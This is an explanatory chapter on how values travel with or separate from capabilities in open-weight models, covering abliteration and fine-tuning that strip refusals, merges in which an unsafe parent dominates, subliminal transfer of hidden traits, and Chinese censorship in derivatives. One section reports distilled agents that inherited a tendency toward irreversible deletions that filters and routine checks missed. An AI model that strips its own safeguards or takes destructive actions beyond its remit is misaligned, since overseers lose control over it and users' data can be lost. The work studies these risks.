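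## Uncensored versions, edited models and merges

Some people edit open-weight models, aiming to remove only the refusals and keep all the capabilities, and publish the results as "uncensored" versions. Their work is a good test of how easily a value separates from a capability, because they are trying to separate the two and doing so in public. In the formula for hitchhiking, they are deliberately raising r, the rate at which a lineage's capability separates from its founder's values.

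### How editors remove refusals

One way is to train the model further on conversations in which every request gets an answer, often made by deleting the refusals from an existing collection. The model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining and picks up the manner of the new examples. This is recombination because the skills come from one lineage and the behaviour from whoever wrote the examples, which may be another model. Fine-tuning can change any value that shows in the examples, and also values that the editor never thought about, as the experiments with insecure code and bad advice showed.

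Abliteration removes a model's refusals without further training. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled refusal in 13 chat models. An editor estimates this pattern and alters the parameters so that the model can no longer produce it. Nothing comes from another lineage, so the closest biological comparison is a mutation that disables a gene. The effect on hitchhiking is still the same, because the descendants have the founder's skills without its refusals. The method suits behaviour that has a compact signal inside the model, and the editor has to know what to look for.

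Merging combines the parameters of several models, for example by averaging them. The models usually share a base model. Merging is the closest parallel to sexual reproduction, and it can affect every value on which the parents differ, even if nobody has noticed the difference. It is a poor way to remove a value that all the parents share, so merging ten derivatives of one base model will probably preserve the values they all inherited from it.

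Lin, Li and colleagues (*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models by following the links between models and training data on Hugging Face. They gave harmful prompts to a sample of these models and to the models those were derived from, and counted a prompt as answered if the reply contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases.

| How the uncensored version was made | Harmful prompts its parents answered | Harmful prompts it answered |
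|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

The merges mostly combined models that already answered such prompts. Compressed copies, which take up less memory, behave much like the original model. The measure is crude because a rambling or useless reply also counts as an answer.

### What the edits leave in place

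A refusal is a narrow behaviour that comes at an identifiable moment, in response to a recognisable kind of request, and usually in similar words. A political slant shows throughout an answer, in which facts are included and how much space each side gets, and it can affect thousands of topics that never trigger a refusal.

Sokhansanj (2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*) tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Compliance rose least on prompts that invited biased or stereotyped answers. Sokhansanj suggests that people who modify models may not care about permitting bias and may focus on removing other kinds of refusal. If so, the reluctance to give biased answers survives because few people try to remove it, and the result doesn't show that it would survive a determined attempt.

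Abliteration also has side effects. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites one study in which it made models more optimistic in decisions that had never involved a refusal, and another in which it failed to remove a bias that depended on the script the text was written in. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), an NPR report, the terrorism researcher Samuel Hunter describes abliterated models that cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that models can keep flattering users after they stop refusing requests. Uncensored versions of Chinese models can likewise keep the state's information guidance, its shaping of opinion through what is said and emphasised, after they stop refusing.

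So editing raises r much more for refusals than for other values. When a model family spreads because of its capabilities, many of its derivatives may lose its refusals while nearly all keep its opinions.

### What the edits cost in capability

If removing refusals badly damaged a model's capabilities, few people would use the result, so refusal and capability would be hard to separate in practice. Mathematics is the most sensitive test for this damage. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) explains that a small disturbance early in a chain of reasoning can make the final answer wrong.

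How much capability a model loses depends heavily on the editing tool, and Young reports large differences between tools in earlier comparisons. In his own tests, which included Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, he limited how far each edit could change the first word or so of a model's replies to harmless prompts. Tools commonly use this measure to keep an edited model close to the original, but it did not reliably limit the loss of capability. Someone who relies on it may therefore publish a damaged model without knowing.

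Sokhansanj found that 0.6% of the modified models' replies were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, while the unmodified models produced no errors. He concludes that people who edit models don't need to give up capability to get compliance. However, his prompts were all unsafe requests, so they didn't test maths or general knowledge, and some of the nonsense may come from compression.

Ordinary adaptation can also lower a model's performance. Guo and colleagues' models lost about three points on a general knowledge exam after LoRA training on everyday instructions. People routinely accept losses of that size in a derivative that suits them better. An edit that lowered scores by a point or two would be hard to notice among ordinary versions, but anyone who used the model for sums would notice an edit that ruined its arithmetic.

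Removing refusals doesn't add much ability either. In one study that Young cites, an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their success rate depended on their size.

Developers could lower r by training refusals that are harder to remove. Young tested whether they have by comparing five pairs of older and newer releases, spending the same search effort on every model and counting the remaining refusals on 972 harmful prompts. After abliteration, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older model's. With a different technique, which doesn't first look for a refusal pattern, the range was 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only the increase in the OLMo pair after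 abliteration clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs.

One experimental defence, a training method that spreads the refusal signal over more of the reply, limited the fall in refusals after abliteration to 10%, compared with 70–80% for ordinary models. But defences designed to withstand fine-tuning did little to protect a Llama model from abliteration, which still succeeded in 79–98% of cases, compared with 99% for the undefended model.

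### Merging safe and unsafe parents

Hasan Hammoud and colleagues studied merges of safe and unsafe models in 2024. According to *AlignMerge* (2025), they found that one misaligned parent could dominate the merged model's safety behaviour while barely changing its scores on ordinary tasks. A developer who checked only those scores would not notice the safety problem.

Other merges answer harmful prompts at a rate between those of their parents. Lin and colleagues describe a merge that answered 58% of harmful prompts, while its parents answered 85% and 47%. The most compliant of the 20 modified models in Sokhansanj's tests was a merge, which refused less often than the one parent he also tested.

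A refusing parent can dominate too. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, made two versions of a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters. One learned to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and the other to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale. Averaging the two in equal parts gives

merged parameters = original + ½ × (refusing version's changes) + ½ × (grading version's changes)

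The models were merged by four standard methods, two of which also discard some of the changes. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of disguised harmful requests, close to the refusing parent's 88%, but they lost finer judgement. Their grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 12.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They also refused 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original model.

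The two sets of changes didn't oppose each other, but the refusing version's changes were four to five times as large as the grading version's in every layer. To reduce that gap, the researchers retrained the refusing version on only as many examples as the grading version had seen. With three of the methods, grading accuracy was still at most 10.5%. With the fourth, it rose to 20%, but the refusal rate fell to 29%.

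The parent whose training changed the parameters more may therefore tend to dominate the merged model, whether its values are good or bad. That could also explain some cases where an unsafe parent dominates, although Choudhary and colleagues tested only one small model and one pair of parents.

Merging can also repair safety. According to *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), merging a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning limits the damage to safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) does this only for the layers that fine-tuning has moved away from a safe reference model. On a Llama 2 model trained on school maths, the method cut harmful answers from 27.8% to 7.5% on one set of prompts and from 16.4% to 5.7% on another. Maths accuracy fell only from 27.4% to 27.0%, compared with 22.7% before any maths training. *BYOL* (2026) adapted Gemma 3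 to Chichewa and Māori. On English tests of bias and toxicity, its merged models closely matched the original, while the unmerged versions did worst.

Merging a chat model with its base model can weaken its safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed chat models with the base models they came from. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a toxicity test fell to about the base model's level, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. This suggests that chat training had made the models less toxic without removing much of their hazardous knowledge. The paper argues that such a merge must be at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Its results support this for two models and two tests, but it is doubtful as a general rule. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a merged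 model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its parents did.

### What an automatic search for good merges selects

Choosing how much of each parent to use in each layer is tedious, so developers also automate it. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) introduced a search that generates many candidate merges, tests them, and builds the next round from the best, with the aim of producing a model that outperforms every parent. *Model Merging* (2026) describes such searches as driven by fitness, meaning performance on a validation test.

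Values affect the outcome only if they affect the score or correlate with something that does. If a search picks the best of 100 candidates whose scores follow a bell curve, the winner will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the tendency to refuse has a correlation of −0.2 with the score among the candidates, the winner's tendency to refuse will on average be 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations below the mean. This happens even if nobody prefers a less cautious model. If the test also marks a refusal as a wrong answer, the search selects against refusals directly.

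Hammoud and colleagues added synthetic safety data to the merging process, so that it optimised safety along with everything else. In the selection formula, this gives safety a positive *b* inside the search, without the developer having to make any parent model safer.

### How many uncensored models there are

The security firm 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies of such models and 547 merges (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). People published an average of about 89 originals a month until an automated editing tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. NPR reported that the number of abliterated models rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026.

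Even so, these models are a tiny part of the site, both by number and by downloads. The 12,182 models, copies and merges that 10a Labs found amount to about 0.5% of the 2.56 million models on Hugging Face in February 2026. By September 2025, Sokhansanj had recorded 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 modified models, while a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Fine-tuned models in general are more widely used, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning.

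Lin and colleagues report far more downloads, an average of 15,461 per uncensored model, which implies about 179 million in total. But they count any model without safeguards as uncensored, including base models that never had any. Seven general-purpose models from Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of those 179 million downloads.

Download counts have other weaknesses, which bias them in different directions. Hugging Face counts downloads per repository, so a cloud server that fetches a model every time it starts adds many downloads, while a person who runs one saved copy for a year adds one. The count was missing for about 10% of Sokhansanj's models. An original model's count also misses use of its copies. Each original in 10a Labs' data has 2.4 compressed copies on average, many under other people's accounts, and other sites host copies too. Of the 1,643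 applications on GitHub that 10a Labs linked to uncensored models, 43% mentioned Ollama, a separate service for running models locally, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. On the other hand, hosted services such as company chatbots and paid interfaces mostly run ordinary models, and they generate few downloads however many people use them. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

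It is harder to say whether use of uncensored versions is growing faster than use of their parent models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) notes that the site publishes no download history, so researchers have to record the totals every day. The same study found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads, so a few popular models could hide almost any trend among the rest. Upload counts are a poor measure of demand, since 61% of the producers that 10a Labs identified had published only one uncensored model. The number of new applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the surge in uploads, and 10a Labs links it to easier installation. Without a comparable count for ordinary models, this growth doesn't show that uncensored models are gaining share.

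Editors' tendency to move to the newest models also helps keep the niche small. Uncensored versions multiplied after each major release of an open model, as editors turned to the newest family. Chinese models made up 1% of new uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, a rise 10a Labs attributes mainly to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to a particular interest in Chinese ones. A one-way change builds up over generations only if people keep building on the edited copies. If editors instead start from each new official release, its refusals are intact and they have to remove them again.

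### Whether easy separation makes a value neutral

If anyone can have the capability with or without the refusals, the two become less correlated, which shrinks the indirect term in the selection formula. A value is then less likely to spread just because it comes with a capability. The direct term, *b*, remains, because the ease of editing doesn't affect whether users care about refusals.

Small user preferences matter more when an edit removes little capability. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each standard deviation of capability adds 0.5 to a model's relative fitness, and that an edit lowers refusals by two standard deviations and capability by 0.1 standard deviations. The lost capability reduces fitness by 0.05, so the edited model breaks even if users' preference for fewer refusals adds 0.025 to fitness per standard deviation. If the edit lowered capability by a full standard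 deviation, the preference would have to be ten times as strong. Chance is also less likely to outweigh a small preference among thousands of derivatives than among a few makers of base models.

Some users clearly want uncensored models. 10a Labs reports that one commercial AI service commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known model editor and sells access to uncensored products. NPR found people who wanted such models for pornography, crime, security research or freedom from the big companies' rules. Most users of open models apparently don't seek them out. As a result, uncensored models can keep a small, roughly constant share even though selection is strong.

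If 2% of users insist on a model that never refuses, and the other 98% slightly prefer the official version because it is better tested, the uncensored version will spread until it serves the 2% and then stop. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a variant's advantage disappears as it becomes more common. Once the uncensored version's share stops changing, refusals might look neutral. But if a new model family wiped out the existing uncensored versions, demand from the 2% would soon restore their old share, whereas a neutral trait would have no tendency to recover. The waves of editing after each major release fit a recovery driven by demand, although they may partly reflect hobbyists who enjoy the editing whether or not anyone uses the result.

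## What a student model inherits from its teacher

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, so unlike merging and abliteration, it doesn't require access to the model's parameters. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, explains that developers first used distillation to make small models with abilities comparable to large ones. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

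A student can differ from its teacher in size and design because it trains on text, such as worked solutions, that any model can learn from. Capabilities can therefore pass between model lineages that share no parameters. Reasoning is among the most expensive capabilities to develop, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation a shortcut to it. The foundation also describes tests in which researchers in China bypassed several Chinese models' instructions about their identity. Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. The foundation takes this as evidence of distillation, although a model could also learn such statements from chatbot conversations on the web.

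Learning from a model of another lineage can also harm the student. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that Qwen models lost capability after training on ordinary chat answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, although both teachers were stronger. A developer who wants one skill from a rival's model therefore has a reason to collect answers on that skill and little else.

In the hitchhiking formula, distillation raises the recombination rate r if the student gains the teacher's capability but keeps its own values. It raises r less if the student also takes on the teacher's values.

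### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up its teacher's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher to prefer a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A filter kept only correctly formatted numbers and separators, so the animal never appeared. A student trained on the sequences then preferred the same animal more often. The effect also occurred with code and mathematical reasoning, and in some cases the student picked up broader misalignment. Neither human readers nor AI classifiers could reliably find the trait in the data.

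The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A student that started from the same Qwen model and was trained on those sequences named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings.

Capabilities can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen model that was trained to count letters and then answered everyday instructions unrelated to counting. Training on those answers made a fresh copy of the original model better at counting letters. A control student, trained on answers from a teacher that had not learned to count letters, stayed at the original model's 26.6% accuracy.

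### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's number sequences mostly failed to pass on its preference to a student built from a different base model. They also gave a theoretical explanation, and a simplified version needs only a little algebra.

Suppose teacher and student begin as identical copies, and the teacher's training then changes each parameter i by a small amount Δᵢ. Take any prompt, such as a request for numbers, and let Jᵢ be how strongly the model's output on that prompt responds to parameter i. The gap between the two models' outputs is the sum of Jᵢ × Δᵢ over all parameters. One small training step that narrows the gap changes the student's parameter i by

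η × gap × Jᵢ

where η is the size of the step. To check whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply each of the teacher's changes by the student's change in the same parameter and add up the results:

sum of Δᵢ × (η × gap × Jᵢ) = η × gap²

A square is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the prompt was about.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and the teacher's training raises the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.3. If the output on number prompts depends on them with weights 1 and 2, the teacher's and student's outputs differ by 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. With η = 0.1, the student's parameters rise by 0.07 and 0.14. If the second parameter also controls a liking for owls, the student gains almost half of the teacher's liking by imitating numbers.

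The guarantee applies only to the teacher's change as a whole. If the teacher's training had lowered the first parameter by 0.1, the gap would be 0.5 and the student's first parameter would still rise by 0.05, moving in the opposite direction from the teacher's. If training changed a hundred of the teacher's habits, the student may therefore pick up some of those changes and move away from others. The argument also assumes that the changes are small and that the student is trained on the teacher's exact output instead of a sample of text. If the student starts from a different model, the gap includes every other difference between the two, and the student's parameters affect its output differently from the teacher's. The sum is then no longer a square, and the student may move in any direction.

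*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which the student learns a direction in its internal activity that produces the trait. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding such a direction to a model did not make it favour the animal, and students did not inherit the preference from their teachers. The directions were also partly specific to each model, which would explain why transfer is weaker between model families.

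### When teacher and student differ

Later experiments show that a shared starting point makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. After training on the same million sequences from the cat-loving Qwen model, a Llama model named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 beforehand.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many pairs of small research models. These included several versions of one model, Pythia, trained from different random initial parameters or with the training text in a different order. Tang and colleagues gave the teachers a favourite animal, trained students on the teachers' number sequences, and counted how often a student was more likely to name that animal than any control student was.

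| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial parameters and text order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two separate families | 14% | 2.5 points |

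Every kind of pair beat the controls more often than expected by chance, but most of the gains between different models were tiny. In Pythia, the largest gains between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language ability. Shared initial parameters gave no clear advantage in OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points for all other kinds of pairs.

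The results change when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. A teacher that continues a sentence with "Paris" may also have given "Lyon" a 3% chance, and many developers train students to match all of these probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write continuations of ordinary text while a bear-loving teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. Students built from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Although the text never mentioned bears, the teacher put bear-related words among its ten most likely next words more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. Leaving animal names out of the training signal sharply reduced the transfer, and nearly eliminated it in one pair of different models.

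Developers have these probabilities for their own models and for open-weight ones. Companies that distil a competitor's closed model usually see only its text. If that text consists of numbers, it transfers hidden preferences much less well to a model from a different family, but ordinary prose may transfer them better. In 2026 Andrew Draganov and colleagues reported that preferences passed between model families through natural-language text, even after filtering.

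Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow the effect. *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an overview by the security company Penligent, cites a 2026 paper in which the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the parameters instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues found the effect with all parameters adjusted, but in a much smaller model.

### DeepSeek as a finance teacher

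In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of models, published a test closer to commercial practice. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model that refuses questions about politically sensitive Chinese topics or slants its answers. The main student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the student made a mistake on a finance problem, DeepSeek wrote a short hint at the first wrong step. The student continued from there, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens it wrote. None of the training material covered politically sensitive Chinese topics.

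CTGT's chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, described the evaluation on the forum Hacker News under the name cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The evaluation used 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese topic with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. This separates reluctance about China from reluctance about painful subjects in general. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored how fully each answer dealt with the facts, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human ratings. Penligent gives the results as avoidance scores from 0 (a full answer) to 100 (complete avoidance).

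| Model | Chinese topics | Matched topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| After training with its own hints | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |
| After training with DeepSeek's hints | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

Gorlla says that every student stayed within one point of its base model. By these figures, however, the student with DeepSeek's hints moved 1.8 points, away from its teacher's pattern. That change is small compared with DeepSeek's gap of 45.5 points.

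*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) is a report on the study for the news site Semafor. The headline is too strong, because CTGT started from an American model that had no such censorship to undo. Albergotti notes that the research covers only one pair of models, doesn't establish why the censorship didn't carry over, and left out prompts that might trigger general safety rules. CTGT also sells distilled finance models, though it says they don't use Chinese teachers.

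Some Hacker News readers called the result obvious because finance lessons contain nothing about Chinese politics. Gorlla replied that CTGT had expected it and that the policy debate needed data. A bigger problem is that the student taught with its own hints did about as well at finance as the one taught with DeepSeek's. CTGT's headline score of 83.61% on a finance test came from the student taught with its own hints. The experiment therefore shows a student gaining a skill without acquiring DeepSeek's politics, but it is weak evidence that the skill came from DeepSeek.

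### Agents that learned to delete

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) reports a much more worrying result. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. This teacher wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as producing a report. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of the same Llama model on the rest.

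The student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the rules, where it could either delete something or take a milder step. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied widely across the three training runs, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Part of the increase came from the short format of the plans, which taught students to act at once. A student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions still did so in 6.9% of trials.

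In a second environment, agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its sessions there, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the student of the reversible teacher. The student did about as well as the original on tests of knowledge and maths, and it mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete, so routine checks might have missed the problem.

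Better filtering didn't make the students safer. Another model checked 1,200 plans for any hint of destruction and removed only one. Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the tendency. The original filter may have contributed, because it removed 39% to 84% of the teacher's plans, and which tasks remained could reveal the teacher's habits. But with larger models the filter removed few plans, and students still picked up the tendency.

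Dang and colleagues also tried a student from a different model family than its teacher, as in CTGT's pairing. When Llama taught Qwen, destructive first choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, although they fell to 3.6% in one of the three runs. This 9.3-point rise may have nothing to do with deletion, since a Llama student's rate rose 15.2 points after learning from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. But in an earlier test with only 20 tasks, a Qwen student's preference for one shell command rose from 0% to 45%, more than the Llama student's rise from 5% to 30%. Using a student from a different family therefore gives less protection than CTGT's result suggests, at least when the teacher writes whole plans instead of short hints.

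Whether a habit is general or conditional may also affect whether students inherit it. DeepSeek's avoidance depends on the topic, whereas the Llama teacher's readiness to delete was general. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete only after a trigger phrase, none of its students inherited the habit, even though they came from the same model as the teacher. But that teacher had learned its habit less strongly, which could also explain the result.

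Gorlla plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student such as Qwen. But DeepSeek and Qwen are separate lineages, so they don't share parameters even though both are Chinese. Qwen is also already censored, which would make any inheritance hard to detect. Training a copy of DeepSeek's own base model on a censored version's finance answers would be a better test.

### When values come along

A student is most likely to inherit its teacher's values along with its capabilities when the teacher's outputs display those values, because the student then learns them by ordinary imitation. In one of Dang and colleagues' tests, the filter removed destructive plans but left a teacher's preference for reversible actions visible. The student chose the reversible action in 82.7% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. Students may still learn a visible value poorly.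 *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes students whose rate of being tricked into harmful answers rose by up to 16.6 percentage points after they trained on a teacher's refusals. Leaving out the teacher's nuanced refusals of borderline requests reduced or reversed this increase.

A value that doesn't show in the teacher's outputs is most likely to transfer when teacher and student share a base model. Thousands of people adapt the same few open-weight models, so a model can easily be trained on the outputs of another with the same base. A company that distils its flagship into a smaller model usually can't rely on shared parameters, because the two differ in size. But it has the flagship's output probabilities and can train on every kind of conversation, so most of the flagship's values should transfer. A rival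 that trains its own base model only on the flagship's maths solutions will probably get the mathematical skill without the political values.

These cases are near opposite ends of the hitchhiking table. Suppose a reasoning breakthrough starts in one model out of a thousand. If it spreads mainly through derivatives of that model, r/s may be near 0.01, and 93% of the final population gets its values from the founder. If it spreads mainly through rival developers distilling it into their own models, r/s may be closer to 1, and the founder's values reach hardly any models outside its own family.

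Hidden inheritance should also fade along a chain of students. If each student kept 60% of its teacher's leaning and then taught the next, only about 8% would remain after five rounds, while copying the parameters would preserve all of it. To last, a value that passes only this way needs something to renew it, such as an advantage of its own or a developer who trains it in again.

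## Censorship that spreads with Chinese open-weight models

A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public in China has to make sure that it avoids certain political questions and gives acceptable answers to others. Many of these companies also publish their models' parameters, and developers in other countries download them because the models are cheap and capable. Researchers can therefore track this value as it spreads to places without the pressure that produced it.

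### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) quotes Article 4, which requires providers to uphold "socialist core values" and forbids content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity. The measures apply to every generative AI service offered to the public in China, so foreign companies must also comply if they want Chinese customers.

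In February 2024 a national standards committee published the Basic Requirements, which set pass marks for testing whether a model complies. A company must collect at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers then ask at least 300 of each, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. In a further test, the model must give acceptable answers to 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. The company must also reject any source of training text if more than 5% of it is "illegal or harmful", and it may not train on material that the authorities block, which rules out Wikipedia.

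The rules cover much more than famous forbidden topics, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a 2026 report by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda. The official sample questions include how to promote democracy in Taiwan online and whether foreign media often report inaccurately on China. Before launching a model, a company must file its own test questions and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

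Companies have good reason to take this seriously. In October 2023, shares in the technology company iFlytek fell by nearly 10% after its model described Mao Zedong as narrow-minded and intolerant. In the selection formula, censorship has a large positive *b* inside China, but the benefit depends on meeting a threshold. A company can't legally launch a model that refuses only 90% of the sensitive questions, however good the model is otherwise. The limit on other refusals also rules out a model that refuses half of what anyone asks, so selection favors narrow censorship that leaves the model useful for other work.

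### Why developers elsewhere adopt the models

Users outside China don't need a model that passes these tests. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, explain that DeepSeek's models appealed to users because they were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, and good enough for many purposes. Ito and Takaguchi found that Alibaba's Qwen models stood out in Japan for their command of Japanese and for a licence with fewer commercial restrictions than Llama's.

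Colville and colleagues report that Qwen was the base of 39% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts Qwen's share of new derivatives at 69% in February 2026, and the share of all Chinese models at 70%. The two Qwen figures may not be comparable, because the report leaves out repackaged copies, derivatives with five or fewer downloads, and base models that are not on its list of about 1,500. Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5 that February may also have raised the 69% figure temporarily, but Qwen's share in the report's monthly series was 40% or more from May 2025 onwards, so its lead doesn't depend on one release.

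The most recent count, from a Hugging Face report of summer 2026, is 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. That is about half of the 300,000 that Alibaba claims (The Next Web, *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*). According to the same report, as quoted by Constellation Research, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day over the first seven months of the year, or roughly 40,000 in total. Fortune (2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption produces more derivatives, which attract more users.

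Lambert and Brand describe three waves of adoption since the launch of ChatGPT. The French company Mistral led at first, then Meta with Llama 3, then Chinese developers, and in each wave the leading region had more than half of downloads and derivatives. The best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones on two public rankings in late 2024, and Lambert and Brand think that even a small lead in performance can produce a large one in adoption. This looks like hitchhiking, because if Meta had kept its lead, the developers who build on open models would be copying different political habits, though their own politics would be the same.

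### What stays on the server

Chinese chatbots censor through the model itself and through filters on the company's servers, but only the censorship in the model affects someone who downloads it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the server filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). In March 2025 they asked five services 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and recorded the traffic between the servers and their browser.

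Every service blocked some questions before the model began to answer. Some also stopped after searching the web, and all of them sometimes cut off or removed an answer the model had already begun. When asked in English who leads China, Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping. The full answer reached the researchers' computer, but the page replaced it with a content warning. Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14.

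Companies need these filters because training can't guarantee compliance. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and even a harmless question can lead it to mention something forbidden. The filters on finished answers were also inconsistent. Of the 349 cases in which a question triggered them, only 29 triggered them in all five attempts.

A company's filters don't pass to derivatives of its model, because someone who downloads the model's parameters doesn't get the filters. Testing the company's website may therefore make the model look more censored than its derivatives will be.

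### What travels with the parameters

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, censors its answers even when run on a private computer. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gathered questions about sensitive Chinese topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any that at least one of three American models treated as harmful, then kept the questions that R1 censored, about 10,030. R1 explicitly refused only 2.7% of these. It answered the rest with a stock reply favourable to the Chinese government, without its usual written reasoning.

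The researchers kept only the questions that R1 censored, so their collection can't show how often R1 censors. To measure that, they had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. It censored two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, the 1958 to 1962 campaign that caused a famine.

DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13% of the original 10,030 questions. This suggests that DeepSeek added much of R1's censorship late in training, and behaviors learned at that stage tend to be lost more easily than opinions learned in pretraining. R1's censorship also varied by language, from 99.6% of the questions when translated into Chinese to 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Some decline was likely in any translation, because the researchers had chosen the questions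 based on R1's responses to the English versions.

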